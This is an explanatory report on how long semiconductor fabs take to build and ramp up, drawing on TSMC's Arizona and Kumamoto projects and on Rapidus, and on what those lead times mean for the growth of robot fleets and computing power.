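# Chip factory construction times and the growth of robot fleets and computing power

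## How a chip factory is built and brought into production

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs are among the most expensive factories in the world, and a new one takes roughly three to five years to go from the start of construction to full output. In some scenarios for advanced AI, robots build more robots, and the number of working robots doubles in a year or less. Each robot would need a processor to run its software, memory, and many small chips that drive motors and read sensors. The time it takes to bring a fab to full output therefore affects whether chip supply or assembly would limit the number of robots.

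Lead time matters because the robot fleet would keep growing while the fab was being built. If the fleet doubles every T years and new chip capacity takes L years to arrive, the fleet grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime. With a doubling time of one year and a lead time of three, a company would have to order a fab for a fleet eight times the present size. A company with enough foresight and money could do that, so a long lead time does not by itself cap growth, but it makes growth depend on speculative investments made years earlier and on suppliers who can fill the orders.

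### From empty site to finished cleanroom

Few sites suit a fab, which needs a large plot, ground that barely vibrates, and steady water and power, among other things (VerWey, 2021, *No Permits, No Fabs*). VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Design and permits take 6 to 12 months, according to SupplyICs' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, a vendor's guide whose figures are good only as rough estimates. A large American project can take far longer. The memory maker Micron announced its fabs in Clay, New York, in October 2022 and planned to start construction in 2024, according to the website AMTS. The federal government did not complete its environmental decision on the project's subsidy until 16 December 2025,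 according to *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, a web page from the US standards agency NIST.

*Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), written for the American builder JE Dunn, divides construction into three phases: base build, process lateral systems and tool install. The base build, which covers the factory's shell and main supporting plant, takes 12 to 18 months according to both SupplyICs and another vendor's guide, iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*. Wafers never enter most of the building's volume. In the fabs that Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes, three of the four levels support the cleanroom, the filtered hall where production happens.

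Process lateral systems are the pipes, ducts and cables that carry ultrapure water, gases, chemicals and power to the spot where each machine will stand. Contractors assemble much of this pipework on racks off site, then lift it in. This stage, along with cleaning and balancing the air, takes 6 to 12 months. The work also needs scarce tradespeople. Entegris' *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence* summarises a panel at which Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte said a single very large project can need 500 to 800 welders at its peak, more than many regions can supply. JE Dunn counts a cleanroom as "ready for equipment" once it meets its cleanliness level and the connection points for the machines have passed their own quality checks.

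### From the first machine to full output

Most of the money goes on tool move-in, the installation of the production machines. A large new fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the facility accounts for $4–6 billion, according to Exyte figures reported by Semiconductor Digest. Such a fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to pipes, cables and exhausts, so about 100,000 connections have to be fitted and tested. A machine costs from $10–20 million up to $400 million, according to ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*. The most expensive are lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. VerWey quotes ASML's description of one being shipped in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

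If they have the funding, buyers reserve scarce machines 18 to 24 months ahead, while the building is still under construction. The two vendor guides allow 6 to 15 months for installation and qualification together, while Tom's Hardware gives 12 to 24 months to equip a fab fully. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different amounts of equipment, since a fab can begin work with a fraction of its machines. Micron hopes to equip part of its first New York fab in nine months.

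Engineers then run test wafers. To make a chip, machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand such steps and has around 80 patterned layers. A rule of thumb in the industry is a day to a day and a half per layer, so a wafer takes roughly three or four months to finish. It spends much of that time waiting for the next machine. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish each one has 80,000 in process. The first saleable chips therefore come months after the first wafer is started. The long cycle also slows learning, because engineers can check partly finished wafers but see the complete result of a change only three or four times a year.

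The next step is qualification, in which the manufacturer shows that the line reliably meets its specifications. Each customer then does the same for its own chip made on that line, usually by running samples for weeks at high temperature and raised voltage. Makers of cars and industrial machines ask for more evidence than phone makers do.

Engineers still have to raise the line's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple textbook model, yield is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 large AI processors of 800 mm² each. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about six of them (9%) work, and at 0.1, about 29 (45%) do. The same drop in defects raises the yield of a 10 mm² motor-control chip only from 97% to 99%. Makers reduce the losses on large chips by selling them with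 the faulty sections switched off, but a new line can still reach a good yield on small chips long before it does on large ones.

Meanwhile the fab keeps adding machines and starting more wafers, a period the industry calls the ramp. *Ramping up at warp speed*, an older McKinsey article, describes ramps as often late or over budget, because thousands of machines pass between teams with different incentives and one misstep can delay the rest. McKinsey estimated that better planning and tracking could shorten ramps by 20 percent.

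TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, said on its April 2026 earnings call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (TSMC, 2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, was answering a question about a would-be competitor, and an incumbent benefits if lead times seem long. But the company's budget fits the same schedule. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the $52–56 billion the company then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027, because the money was for supply in 2028 and 2029.

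A factory can therefore be far from shipping chips when its building is finished. The building for TSMC's second fab in Arizona, where the company's first fab ran late, was complete by January 2026. In October, TSMC was still installing machines there and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027 (Zhang 2026, *台积电法说会*). On that schedule, volume production will start at least 18 months after the building was finished, and output will still have to ramp up.

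### What a typical phase makes and costs

Companies build large sites in phases, each with its own cleanroom. A leading-edge phase starts about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates that TSMC's 2 nm generation will reach about 90,000 wafer starts a month across five phases, or about 18,000 each, though it also mentions estimates as high as 140,000 in total. A phase of this size costs tens of billions of dollars and holds up to about 2,000 machines. An older description from Intel gives 1,200 machines and a price of about $10 billion. TSMC said in January that 1,000 wafers a month of capacity cost substantially more for 2 nm than for 3 nm, and would cost more again for the generation after 2 nm.

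A chipmaker can also get more wafers from its existing fabs. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and increasing the output of its current lines. It is relying on these measures for 2026 and 2027 because nothing it starts building now will be ready in time. They can ease a shortage sooner than a new fab can, but they are limited to the machines already installed.

### Leading-edge and mature chips in a robot

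A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as 28 nm or N3, once referred to a dimension on the chip but no longer matches any actual measurement. Leading-edge nodes are the newest and need EUV lithography. Mature nodes, here 22 nm and above, are older and cheaper, and their production problems have been solved. Many mid-priced processors are made on the nodes in between.

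A robot needs chips from both leading-edge and mature nodes. Its main processor, which runs the neural networks for vision and movement, comes from a leading-edge node or one not far behind, and so do the data-centre processors that train those networks. Other products use the same wafers, and TSMC lists smartphones, AI, cars and connected devices among the uses for its 3 nm node. Most of a robot's chips by count come from mature nodes. These are the motor controllers, power chips, sensors and simple controllers in its joints and hands. TSMC's current mature-node expansion is for similar chips, with image sensors in Kumamoto, Japan, and automotive and industrial chips in Germany.

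Leading-edge chips can be in short supply while mature chips are not, and vice versa. In July 2026, TSMC (2026) said that leading-edge demand exceeded supply, while mature-node demand was not that strong outside areas such as power management and image sensors. A mature fab cannot make leading-edge chips because it has no EUV machines, and its cleanroom may have no space for them. Using spare leading-edge capacity to make motor controllers would be expensive, and customers would first have to redesign and requalify each part. A shortage of one type of chip can therefore prevent robots from being completed even when other types are plentiful.

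### Memory and packaging

Memory chips come from separate fabs, which use their own processes and mostly belong to other companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, is made in the same fabs as ordinary memory, so the two can compete for capacity. HBM also uses logic fabs, because some of the base chips under the stacks come from TSMC's 3 nm lines. Memory fabs have similar lead times to logic fabs, and their owners shift money between sites to shorten them. Construction Owners' *Micron Keeps NY Fab on Track, Accelerates Idaho Expansion* reports that Micron moved about $1.2 billion of federal funding from New York to Idaho, where it could produce advanced memory sooner.

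Packaging follows wafer production. Manufacturers cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and enclose them, often shipping unfinished chips across borders between specialised plants, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) explains. AI processors require advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one part. This is done in separate plants, such as the one Amkor is building with federal money in Peoria, Arizona, mentioned in NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success*.

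A packaging plant costs less than a fab, but it needs its own permits and machines and has its own queue. In January 2026, more than a year after its first Arizona fab entered volume production, TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant there. By July Wei was saying that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. The number of finished AI processors is limited by whichever is scarcest of the working processor chips, the sets of memory and the packaging slots to join them. These limits affect data centres more than robots, whose onboard computers mostly use ordinary low-power memory and simpler packages.

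### Four clocks

People who say how long a fab takes are often timing different things.

| Clock | Starts at | Stops at | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to output | Public announcement | First volume production | 3 to 8 years |
| Groundbreaking to output | Start of construction | First volume production | 2 to 3 years, over 4 in slow cases |
| Groundbreaking to finished building | Start of construction | Shell or cleanroom complete | 1 to 2½ years |
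| First output to full output | First volume production | Planned capacity | 1 to 2 years |

Counting from the announcement is the least informative way to measure how long a fab takes to build, because it includes waiting for subsidies, permits and customers. Micron's first New York fab is now due to open in the third quarter of 2030, nearly eight years after it was announced. Construction Briefing reports that construction starts in the second quarter of 2026 under the revised schedule, a little over four years before the opening. That is still slow compared with the average of 682 days from construction start to production, excluding permitting, that VerWey found across some 635 new fabs of all kinds.

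Reports of the same expert's estimates can measure different periods. Semiconductor Digest reports Blaschitz's estimates for a large fab as about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permitting and design to the start of wafer production. Entegris' summary of his later panel gives almost the same range, about 20 to 40 months, but ends it at "ready for equipment", before any machine is installed. The two endpoints are perhaps a year apart. With either endpoint, the Taiwanese figure is short enough to show that an experienced builder overlaps stages that the vendor guides list in sequence.

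The date of first output is also imprecise, because companies differ on when they declare volume production. TSMC declared it for its 2 nm node in the fourth quarter of 2025. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that the node brought in 8% of wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026 and that TSMC expected the node's yearly output to double in 2027. Some of that increase comes from further phases opening, so it overstates how much a single fab's output still has to grow after its first sales.

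TSMC also quotes a longer figure of five to seven years, which includes developing a new node before building a fab for it. A company adding another fab for a node it already runs skips that development. A robot maker that needs more chips of a known design would therefore wait three to five years for a new fab, plus permitting time if the site is new.

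## TSMC's Arizona fabs, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix, Arizona, its first advanced manufacturing site in the United States. The plan has since grown to about ten fabs, several packaging plants and a research centre, at a cost of $265 billion. As of December 2026 one fab is in production and a second is receiving its machines. TSMC has more practice at building leading-edge fabs than almost any other company, so its Arizona timeline is a fair guide to how quickly an expert builder works in a country that is new to it.

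The table compares TSMC's earlier target dates with the actual or currently expected dates. N4, N3 and N2 are its 4, 3 and 2 nm nodes, and A16 is a later development of N2.

| Fab | Announced | Construction began | Building complete | First machines | Volume production, earlier targets | Volume production, actual or latest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (N4) | May 2020 | April 2021 | July 2022 (structure) | December 2022 | 2024, then 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
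| Second (N3) | December 2022 | By December 2022 | Early 2025 | By October 2026 | 2026, then 2027 or 2028, then 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third (N2, A16) | April 2024 | April 2025 | Not yet | September 2027 (planned) | End of the decade | End of the decade |
| Fourth | March 2025 | April 2026 (early work) | Not yet | No date | None | No date |
| Fifth | March 2025 | December 2026 | Not yet | No date | None | No date |

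The construction dates for the first fab come from Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, a commercial project profile. The move-in date for the third fab comes from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Most of the other dates come from TSMC or the US government.

### The first fab and the reasons for its delay

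When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC (2022) expected to begin N4 production in 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman, told investors that production would slip to 2025. By April 2024 the company was aiming for the first half of 2025, DIGITIMES reported. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, earlier than the revised target, with a yield comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs, according to TSMC.

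Despite the much-discussed delay, the fab therefore started volume production in 2024, the year TSMC had first promised. If the company had meant early 2024, it was most of a year late, but its target specified only the year. Either way, the fab was slow, taking 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production, about twice VerWey's worldwide average. The American average is only slightly longer than the worldwide one. Part of the extra time is due to the fab's size and complexity.

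Liu blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install machines in a leading-edge fab, and TSMC flew in technicians from Taiwan to train local crews. Arizona's building unions disputed this, accusing the company of using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour, and criticised how it ran the site. The dates support Liu's account that the delay came during machine installation, but they don't establish who was at fault. The structure went up in 15 months and the first machines arrived five months later, but volume production began only 22 to 24 months after that. In the vendor guides cited earlier, installation and qualification take only 6 to 15 months.

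The true gap is probably smaller. TSMC displayed only six machines at its December 2022 ceremony, so full-scale installation probably started later. TSMC also had less reason to hurry in 2023, when chip sales slumped and its revenue fell.

Permits are a weaker explanation for the first fab's delay. Wei complained in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needs a permit and that the work takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan. But construction began 11 months after the announcement, and most of the lost time came after the building was up. Permits do affect when a fab can start, and on a site that already has one they seem to delay the start by months. TSMC had planned to break ground on its third fab later in 2025, but did so in April after talks with the US government about faster approvals and the award of an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on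 third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth fab in January 2026. By April it had begun the first stages of construction, according to the same newspaper's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

There is good evidence that Arizona is expensive, but little that high costs delayed the first fab. TSMC forecast in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that new overseas fabs would take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 points later. High costs delay a fab only if its owner waits for money or economises on crews. Federal help could not have changed the first fab's schedule much, because the Commerce Department finalised its award in November 2024, when the fab was already starting up. NIST's *TSMC Arizona* describes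 the award as up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The department pays out the grants as the project reaches construction, production and commercial milestones, which gives TSMC a reason to keep later fabs on schedule.

Management differences are the hardest cause of delay to measure. Employees in Arizona told reporters from the *New York Times* and the magazine *Rest of World* about long hours, rigid hierarchy and friction between Taiwanese managers and American engineers. Their accounts broadly agree, but there is no way to estimate from them how many months the friction added. The fab matched Taiwanese yields despite the friction.

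The best-supported cause of the delay is slow installation of machines by crews new to the work. Crews that have installed the machines in one fab should work faster in the next.

### The second fab

TSMC announced its second fab in December 2022, after construction had begun, and promised 3 nm production in 2026. In January 2024 Liu moved the date to 2027 or 2028. He said that customers' demand decides which technology goes into an overseas fab and that "nothing is definitive", according to TechPowerUp. He also linked the plans to the size of the American subsidies, which the government had not yet decided. By April TSMC had settled on 2028.

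Demand for AI chips then reversed the trend. In April 2025 Wei said that the building was finished ahead of schedule and that TSMC was trying to start production sooner, according to ABC15's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*. In January 2026 he moved the start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). On its October 2026 call, TSMC narrowed this to the third quarter of 2027, which is earlier than the 2028 target but at least half a year later than the 2026 one.

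TSMC began moving machines into the second fab about a year and a half after the building was finished, compared with five months after the structure was finished at the first fab. The two gaps may not be directly comparable, since Blackridge's date for the first fab covers only the structure, while Wei may have meant a more finished building. But fitting out a cleanroom typically takes 6 to 12 months, so something else probably delayed the second fab.

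The most likely reason is that TSMC had timed its machine orders for production in 2028. Machines usually have to be ordered 18 to 24 months ahead, so those ordered in spring 2025, when TSMC decided to speed up, would have arrived from late 2026. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was working with suppliers to bring deliveries forward. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, told investors in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. By October he was describing equipment supply as tight, according to Zhang. Huang's statements could both be true if TSMC can get the machines it ordered years ago but cannot easily get extra ones.

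Outsiders' forecasts for this stage have been unreliable. Investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) expected TSMC to finish installing the machines by the second quarter of 2026, but TSMC had not started installing them by then.

### Whether TSMC has learned to build faster

The second fab is ahead of its last official target, but comparing the time between the same two milestones at each fab is a fairer test of whether TSMC has learned to build faster in the United States.

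| Interval | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to first machines | 20 months | About 45 months | 29 months (planned) |
| First machines to volume production | 22 to 24 months | 9 to 13 months (planned) | No date |
| Start of construction to volume production | 42 to 44 months | 55 to 57 months (planned) | No firm date |

Only the time from first machines to volume production should fall, by about half, as one would expect if inexperienced crews caused the first fab's delay. TSMC now has more than 3,500 employees in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, and many of them have already helped bring one fab into production. But TSMC has not yet met its target for the second fab, and the first delivery of machines, in December 2022, was small, so counting from it overstates how long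 the first fab took.

The total time from groundbreaking to volume production has risen by about a year. That is weak evidence against learning, because TSMC slowed the second fab on purpose while demand and subsidies were uncertain. The third fab is a better test, since TSMC started it early, with government support and customers asking for more. TSMC still plans to take 29 months before the first machines arrive, nine more than the first fab took. If the machines arrive on time and TSMC then matches the second fab's planned pace, volume production would start in mid to late 2028, well ahead of the official target. The total would be about 40 months, only slightly faster than the first fab.

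TSMC has become quicker at starting new fabs. It broke ground on the second fab about 20 months after the first and on the third about 28 months after that. It began early work on the fourth 12 months later and broke ground on the fifth eight months after that. By overlapping projects, TSMC can expand the site faster even if no single fab takes less time to build, but this requires more crews and machines at once. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the construction workforce for the expansion at 12,000 to 15,000.

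A robot fleet that doubled every year would grow about 11-fold in the time TSMC took to bring its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to volume production, and about 25-fold in the time TSMC expects the second to take. Even if fab projects overlapped, each fab would still have to be ordered that far ahead.

### How much time a rush could save

TSMC could probably have built its Arizona fabs faster, since it repeatedly adjusted its schedules to demand. It builds faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 Wei announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Some of that speed may come from work done before the announcement, and the fab joins an existing cluster with experienced staff and suppliers nearby. Still, the short schedule suggests that much of the time taken in Arizona reflects local conditions and choices.

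Since April 2025, TSMC's work on its second fab has been the closest it has come to a rush in Arizona. It had a finished building, plenty of money and customers who wanted chips sooner, and it still expects to need 27 to 29 months to reach volume production. That would be a few months to a year and a half ahead of the 2028 target. TSMC was speeding up a plan already under way, so a fab planned for speed from the start might save more time.

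A government crash programme could also do things that TSMC cannot do alone, such as moving one site to the front of the queue for machines, waiving permits, or bringing in thousands of trained installers from abroad. The Arizona record gives a reasonable range for commercial construction times, but nobody has tried such a programme there, so it gives no direct evidence of how much one could shorten them. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took less time than the first Arizona fab, but it uses older nodes and was also a commercial project.

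### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's promised investment in Arizona has grown much faster than its output there. The company raised its original $12 billion commitment to about $40 billion in December 2022, when it added a second fab, and to more than $65 billion in 2024, when it added a third. Two further commitments of $100 billion each, in March 2025 and July 2026, brought the total to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). When TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the total was $365 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company told Reuters the official total was still $265 billion.

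The latest $100 billion has no construction schedule. When an analyst asked for one in July, Wei said it would depend on the market. The number of fabs is also unclear. The City of Phoenix said the money would pay for four more fabs at 2 nm or beyond, while Wei spoke of "four or more" and agreed that his count included packaging plants. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25–35 billion, so $100 billion would pay for three or four.

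The pledges show where TSMC expects to expand. Once it has built all the announced fabs, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. Zhang reports that TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas. But the total pledged for Arizona has grown 22-fold since 2020, and TSMC has one working fab there so far. Machines installed and wafers started are therefore a better basis for forecasting chip supply than dollars announced.

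### Present output and the wait for packaging

Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips in 2026 for its products, including iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, according to GeekRadar. Apple has not said how large these chips are or how many of each kind it buys, so the number of wafers needed is uncertain. If the average chip measured 60 to 100 mm² and the line had 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, making 100 million working chips in a year would take roughly 8,000 to 14,000 wafers a month.

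That range is plausible for one fab. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year when complete, or about 25,000 a month each. The fab also has customers besides Apple, since the processor designer AMD says it has validated one of its server processors on the Phoenix line. After two years of volume production, the first fab is probably making a substantial share of its planned output, but the figures are too imprecise to show whether it has reached full capacity.

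TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so AI processors made in Arizona generally have to go there before data centres can install them. The flight takes only days, but the processors then join the same packaging queue as wafers made in Taiwan. Another fab in Arizona therefore adds to the supply of AI processors only if packaging capacity grows with it.

TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in April 2026, five years after it broke ground on the first fab. It allocated 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items, compared with 70 to 80% for advanced process nodes. In December it gave no opening date for the Arizona packaging lines.

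## TSMC's Kumamoto fabs and Rapidus in Japan

Japan has been building fabs in the same years as Arizona. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, started production on the date the company had promised. A second fab next to it is about a year behind its original schedule and will start with far fewer wafers than planned. On the northern island of Hokkaido, the state-backed start-up Rapidus is trying to make 2 nm chips, though it has never made a chip for sale.

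### The first Kumamoto fab

When it announced the project in November 2021, TSMC (2021) planned to start construction in 2022 and production by the end of 2024. It set up a subsidiary, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), with Sony's chip business as a minority partner, and broke ground in April 2022. JASM's *工場概要説明* (2025) lists a topping-out ceremony in March 2023 and a Taiwanese-style blessing for the arrival of the machines on 2 October 2023. The builders finished around the turn of the year, so machines were arriving before construction ended.

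TSMC held the opening ceremony for its first Kumamoto fab on 24 February 2024, according to insideHPC's *TSMC Opens JASM Chip Fab Subsidiary in Japan* (2024). Volume production began ten months later, in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024).

| Interval | Kumamoto, first fab (12–28 nm) | Arizona, first fab (N4) |
|---|---|---|
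| Announcement to start of construction | 5 months | 11 months |
| Start of construction to first machines | 18 months | 20 months |
| First machines to volume production | 14 months | 22 to 24 months |
| Start of construction to volume production | 32 months | 42 to 44 months |

Kumamoto is known for being built quickly because people compare it with Arizona. It took 32 months to go from groundbreaking to volume production, about ten months longer than the worldwide average that VerWey found, and Japan's average is even shorter. Many of the fabs in those averages were smaller and simpler. A robot fleet that doubled every year would have grown about sixfold in those 32 months.

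### How much of the speed came from Japan

Kumamoto gained most of its lead over Arizona, eight to ten months, between the arrival of the first machines and volume production. Part of that gain may be an artefact of counting from Arizona's first delivery, which was very small. Popular accounts attribute Kumamoto's speed to crews who worked around the clock, but extra shifts would have helped most before the machines arrived, and Kumamoto was only two months faster in that stage. The crews may still have mattered, since the building might have taken longer without them.

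The Japanese government decided on its subsidy early. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) certified the project in June 2022, seven months after the announcement, whereas in Arizona TSMC waited four and a half years from its announcement for a final award. A table by METI (2025) gives the maximum subsidy as ¥476 billion, well over a third of the fab's $8.6 billion cost. The subsidy cannot explain why work in Kumamoto started when it did, because TSMC broke ground two months before certification. But TSMC knew how much help it would get more than a year before the machines arrived, so it had less reason to slow the project.

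The fab also had access to experienced people. METI's *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2022) gives a planned staff of 1,700, including 300 from Taiwan and 200 from Sony. According to METI's summary of the plan for the second fab, TSMC praised Japan's quick decisions, fast construction, skilled workers, and makers of materials and equipment. TSMC was seeking another subsidy at the time, so some of this praise was probably flattery.

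The evidence for local suppliers is weaker. When production began, JASM had not yet reached its goal of buying half of its indirect materials, such as chemicals and test wafers, within Japan. It had started doing business with more than 140 new suppliers by February 2024. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) found that local companies had won only a limited share of the region's chip-related spending. Large Japanese suppliers elsewhere in the country probably helped more than firms near the site.

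Kumamoto's chips were also easier to make. TSMC had been producing 28 nm chips in volume for more than a decade and had already solved the problems with the process. The 28 nm process also has fewer steps than N4 and needs no EUV machines, so installation and qualification are simpler. Kumamoto gained most of its lead in that stage, where an easier node and more experienced installation crews would both save time. The two first fabs differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the node.

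TSMC originally planned to ship the first 6 and 12 nm chips from its second Kumamoto fab about 34 to 36 months after the start of construction. That is only two to four months longer than the first fab took, which suggests that a moderately harder node adds little time within one country. This evidence is limited, because the schedule was only a plan and 6 nm is much less advanced than 3 nm.

Comparing fabs at the same node suggests that location has a larger effect. At 3 nm, TSMC plans to take 15 to 20 months from announcement to production in Tainan, but 27 to 29 months at its second Arizona fab, even though that schedule was accelerated and the building was already up. TSMC currently expects production in Kumamoto to start 34 months after it announced the change to 3 nm, which gives little reason to think that Japan would match Taiwan.

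So the easier node probably explains much of Kumamoto's lead after the machines arrived. Japan's clearest advantage was a quick start. Construction began five months after the announcement, and a subsidy was settled soon afterwards. Because its node is mature, Kumamoto is a better guide than Arizona to the supply of motor controllers and sensors for robots, but a worse guide to the supply of their main processors.

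### Weak demand after the opening

The fab started production on time, but not at full capacity. The 2022 plan was for 55,000 wafers a month, but TSMC intended to start in December 2024 with only part of the equipment and add the rest gradually. TSMC does not publish utilization rates for individual fabs, so outsiders have only indirect evidence. In January 2025, DIGITIMES was already describing "early headwinds" at the fab. A year later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) described demand for car chips at TSMC's Japanese operations as lacklustre.

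Kyushu's 60% rise in chip output says little about this one fab, because the region has many other plants.

In October 2026 TSMC changed its plan for the fab, which will stop making 12 to 16 nm chips and make only mature-node chips, with 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nm, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). That cuts the planned total by 10,000 wafers a month, or 18%. If demand is as weak as the reports suggest, robot makers could use some of this capacity without any new construction, once they had qualified their chips on the line.

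### The second Kumamoto fab changes node

TSMC and its partners announced the second fab in February 2024, shortly before the first one opened. TrendForce (2024) reported that construction would start at the end of that year and that the two fabs together would make more than 100,000 wafers a month. The start slipped. By February 2025, according to DIGITIMES, JASM said only that construction would begin that year, possibly after the first quarter, but it kept its 2027 production target.

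On 5 February 2026, Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that TSMC now planned to make 3 nm chips at the fab because of strong demand from AI. TSMC described the fab as under construction in a statement quoted in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026). The Taiwanese and Japanese governments both had to approve the change.

| Version of the plan | Node | Wafers a month | Start of production |
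|---|---|---|---|
| Original, February 2024 | 6 and 12 nm, plus 40 nm | 48,000, plus 15,000 at 40 nm | October to December 2027 |
| Taiwan's approval, March 2026 | 3 nm | 15,000 | 2028 |
| Japan's approval, October 2026 | 3 nm | 6,000 in the first phase | December 2028 |

The figures for Taiwan's approval come from Tseng's Focus Taiwan article. The two approvals may not conflict, since METI has so far approved only a first phase. Newtalk reports that the final capacity will depend on how much the Japanese government pays, and that METI has requested the money in its 2027 budget.

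Production at the second fab has slipped by 12 to 14 months from the original plan. Weak demand for the chips TSMC had meant to make there is the most likely reason for the early part of the delay. TSMC had just finished the fab next door on schedule, so it knew how to build on the site, but it had little reason to hurry while car-chip customers were buying less. Records of construction times can therefore overstate as well as understate how long a fab needs to take. Some projects were slow because their owners were content to wait, and a boom in robots would remove that cause of delay.

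Changing the node then caused further delay. A 3 nm line needs EUV machines and a different set of other tools. With the usual lead time of 18 to 24 months, machines ordered in February 2026 would arrive between August 2027 and February 2028. That fits the schedule in Business Recorder's *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028* (2026), which has installation and production both beginning in 2028. TSMC would then have less than a year between installation and production, compared with 14 months at the first Kumamoto fab. This is more plausible because the first phase is small and needs fewer machines.

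The loss of volume is larger, as the first phase will have one eighth of the capacity that TSMC originally planned for 6 and 12 nm chips. METI attributed the cut to making higher-performance products, and the costs support this explanation. The original plan would have cost about $220 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. TrendForce cited an estimate of $17 billion for the 3 nm fab from the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. If that covers 15,000 wafers a month, the cost is about $1.1 billion per 1,000, five times as much.

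After both changes, the approved capacity of the two fabs is 51,000 wafers a month, about half of what TSMC promised in 2024. Each 3 nm wafer holds far more computing power than the wafers it replaces, so the switch could help robot makers that are short of main processors, but those that need cheaper chips at 6 to 16 nm lose a planned source. TSMC switched because AI customers offered a better use for the site, and robot makers would face the same competition unless they could pay as much.

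### The July 2026 earthquake

An earthquake in July 2026 disrupted construction of the second fab. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, acknowledged that it had affected progress, according to 三立新聞網's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響？* (2026). By mid-October METI had approved a plan for production in December 2028, still within the year TSMC had given in March. The earthquake may have used up any slack in the schedule. TSMC expects to recover the lost time, but the fab is still unfinished.

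### Rapidus starts from nothing

Rapidus lacks the long production experience that TSMC brings to each new site. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022, and the government has supported it with about $15 billion. It is using IBM technology to develop a 2 nm process at its fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. The process uses a new type of transistor called gate-all-around, in which the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it.

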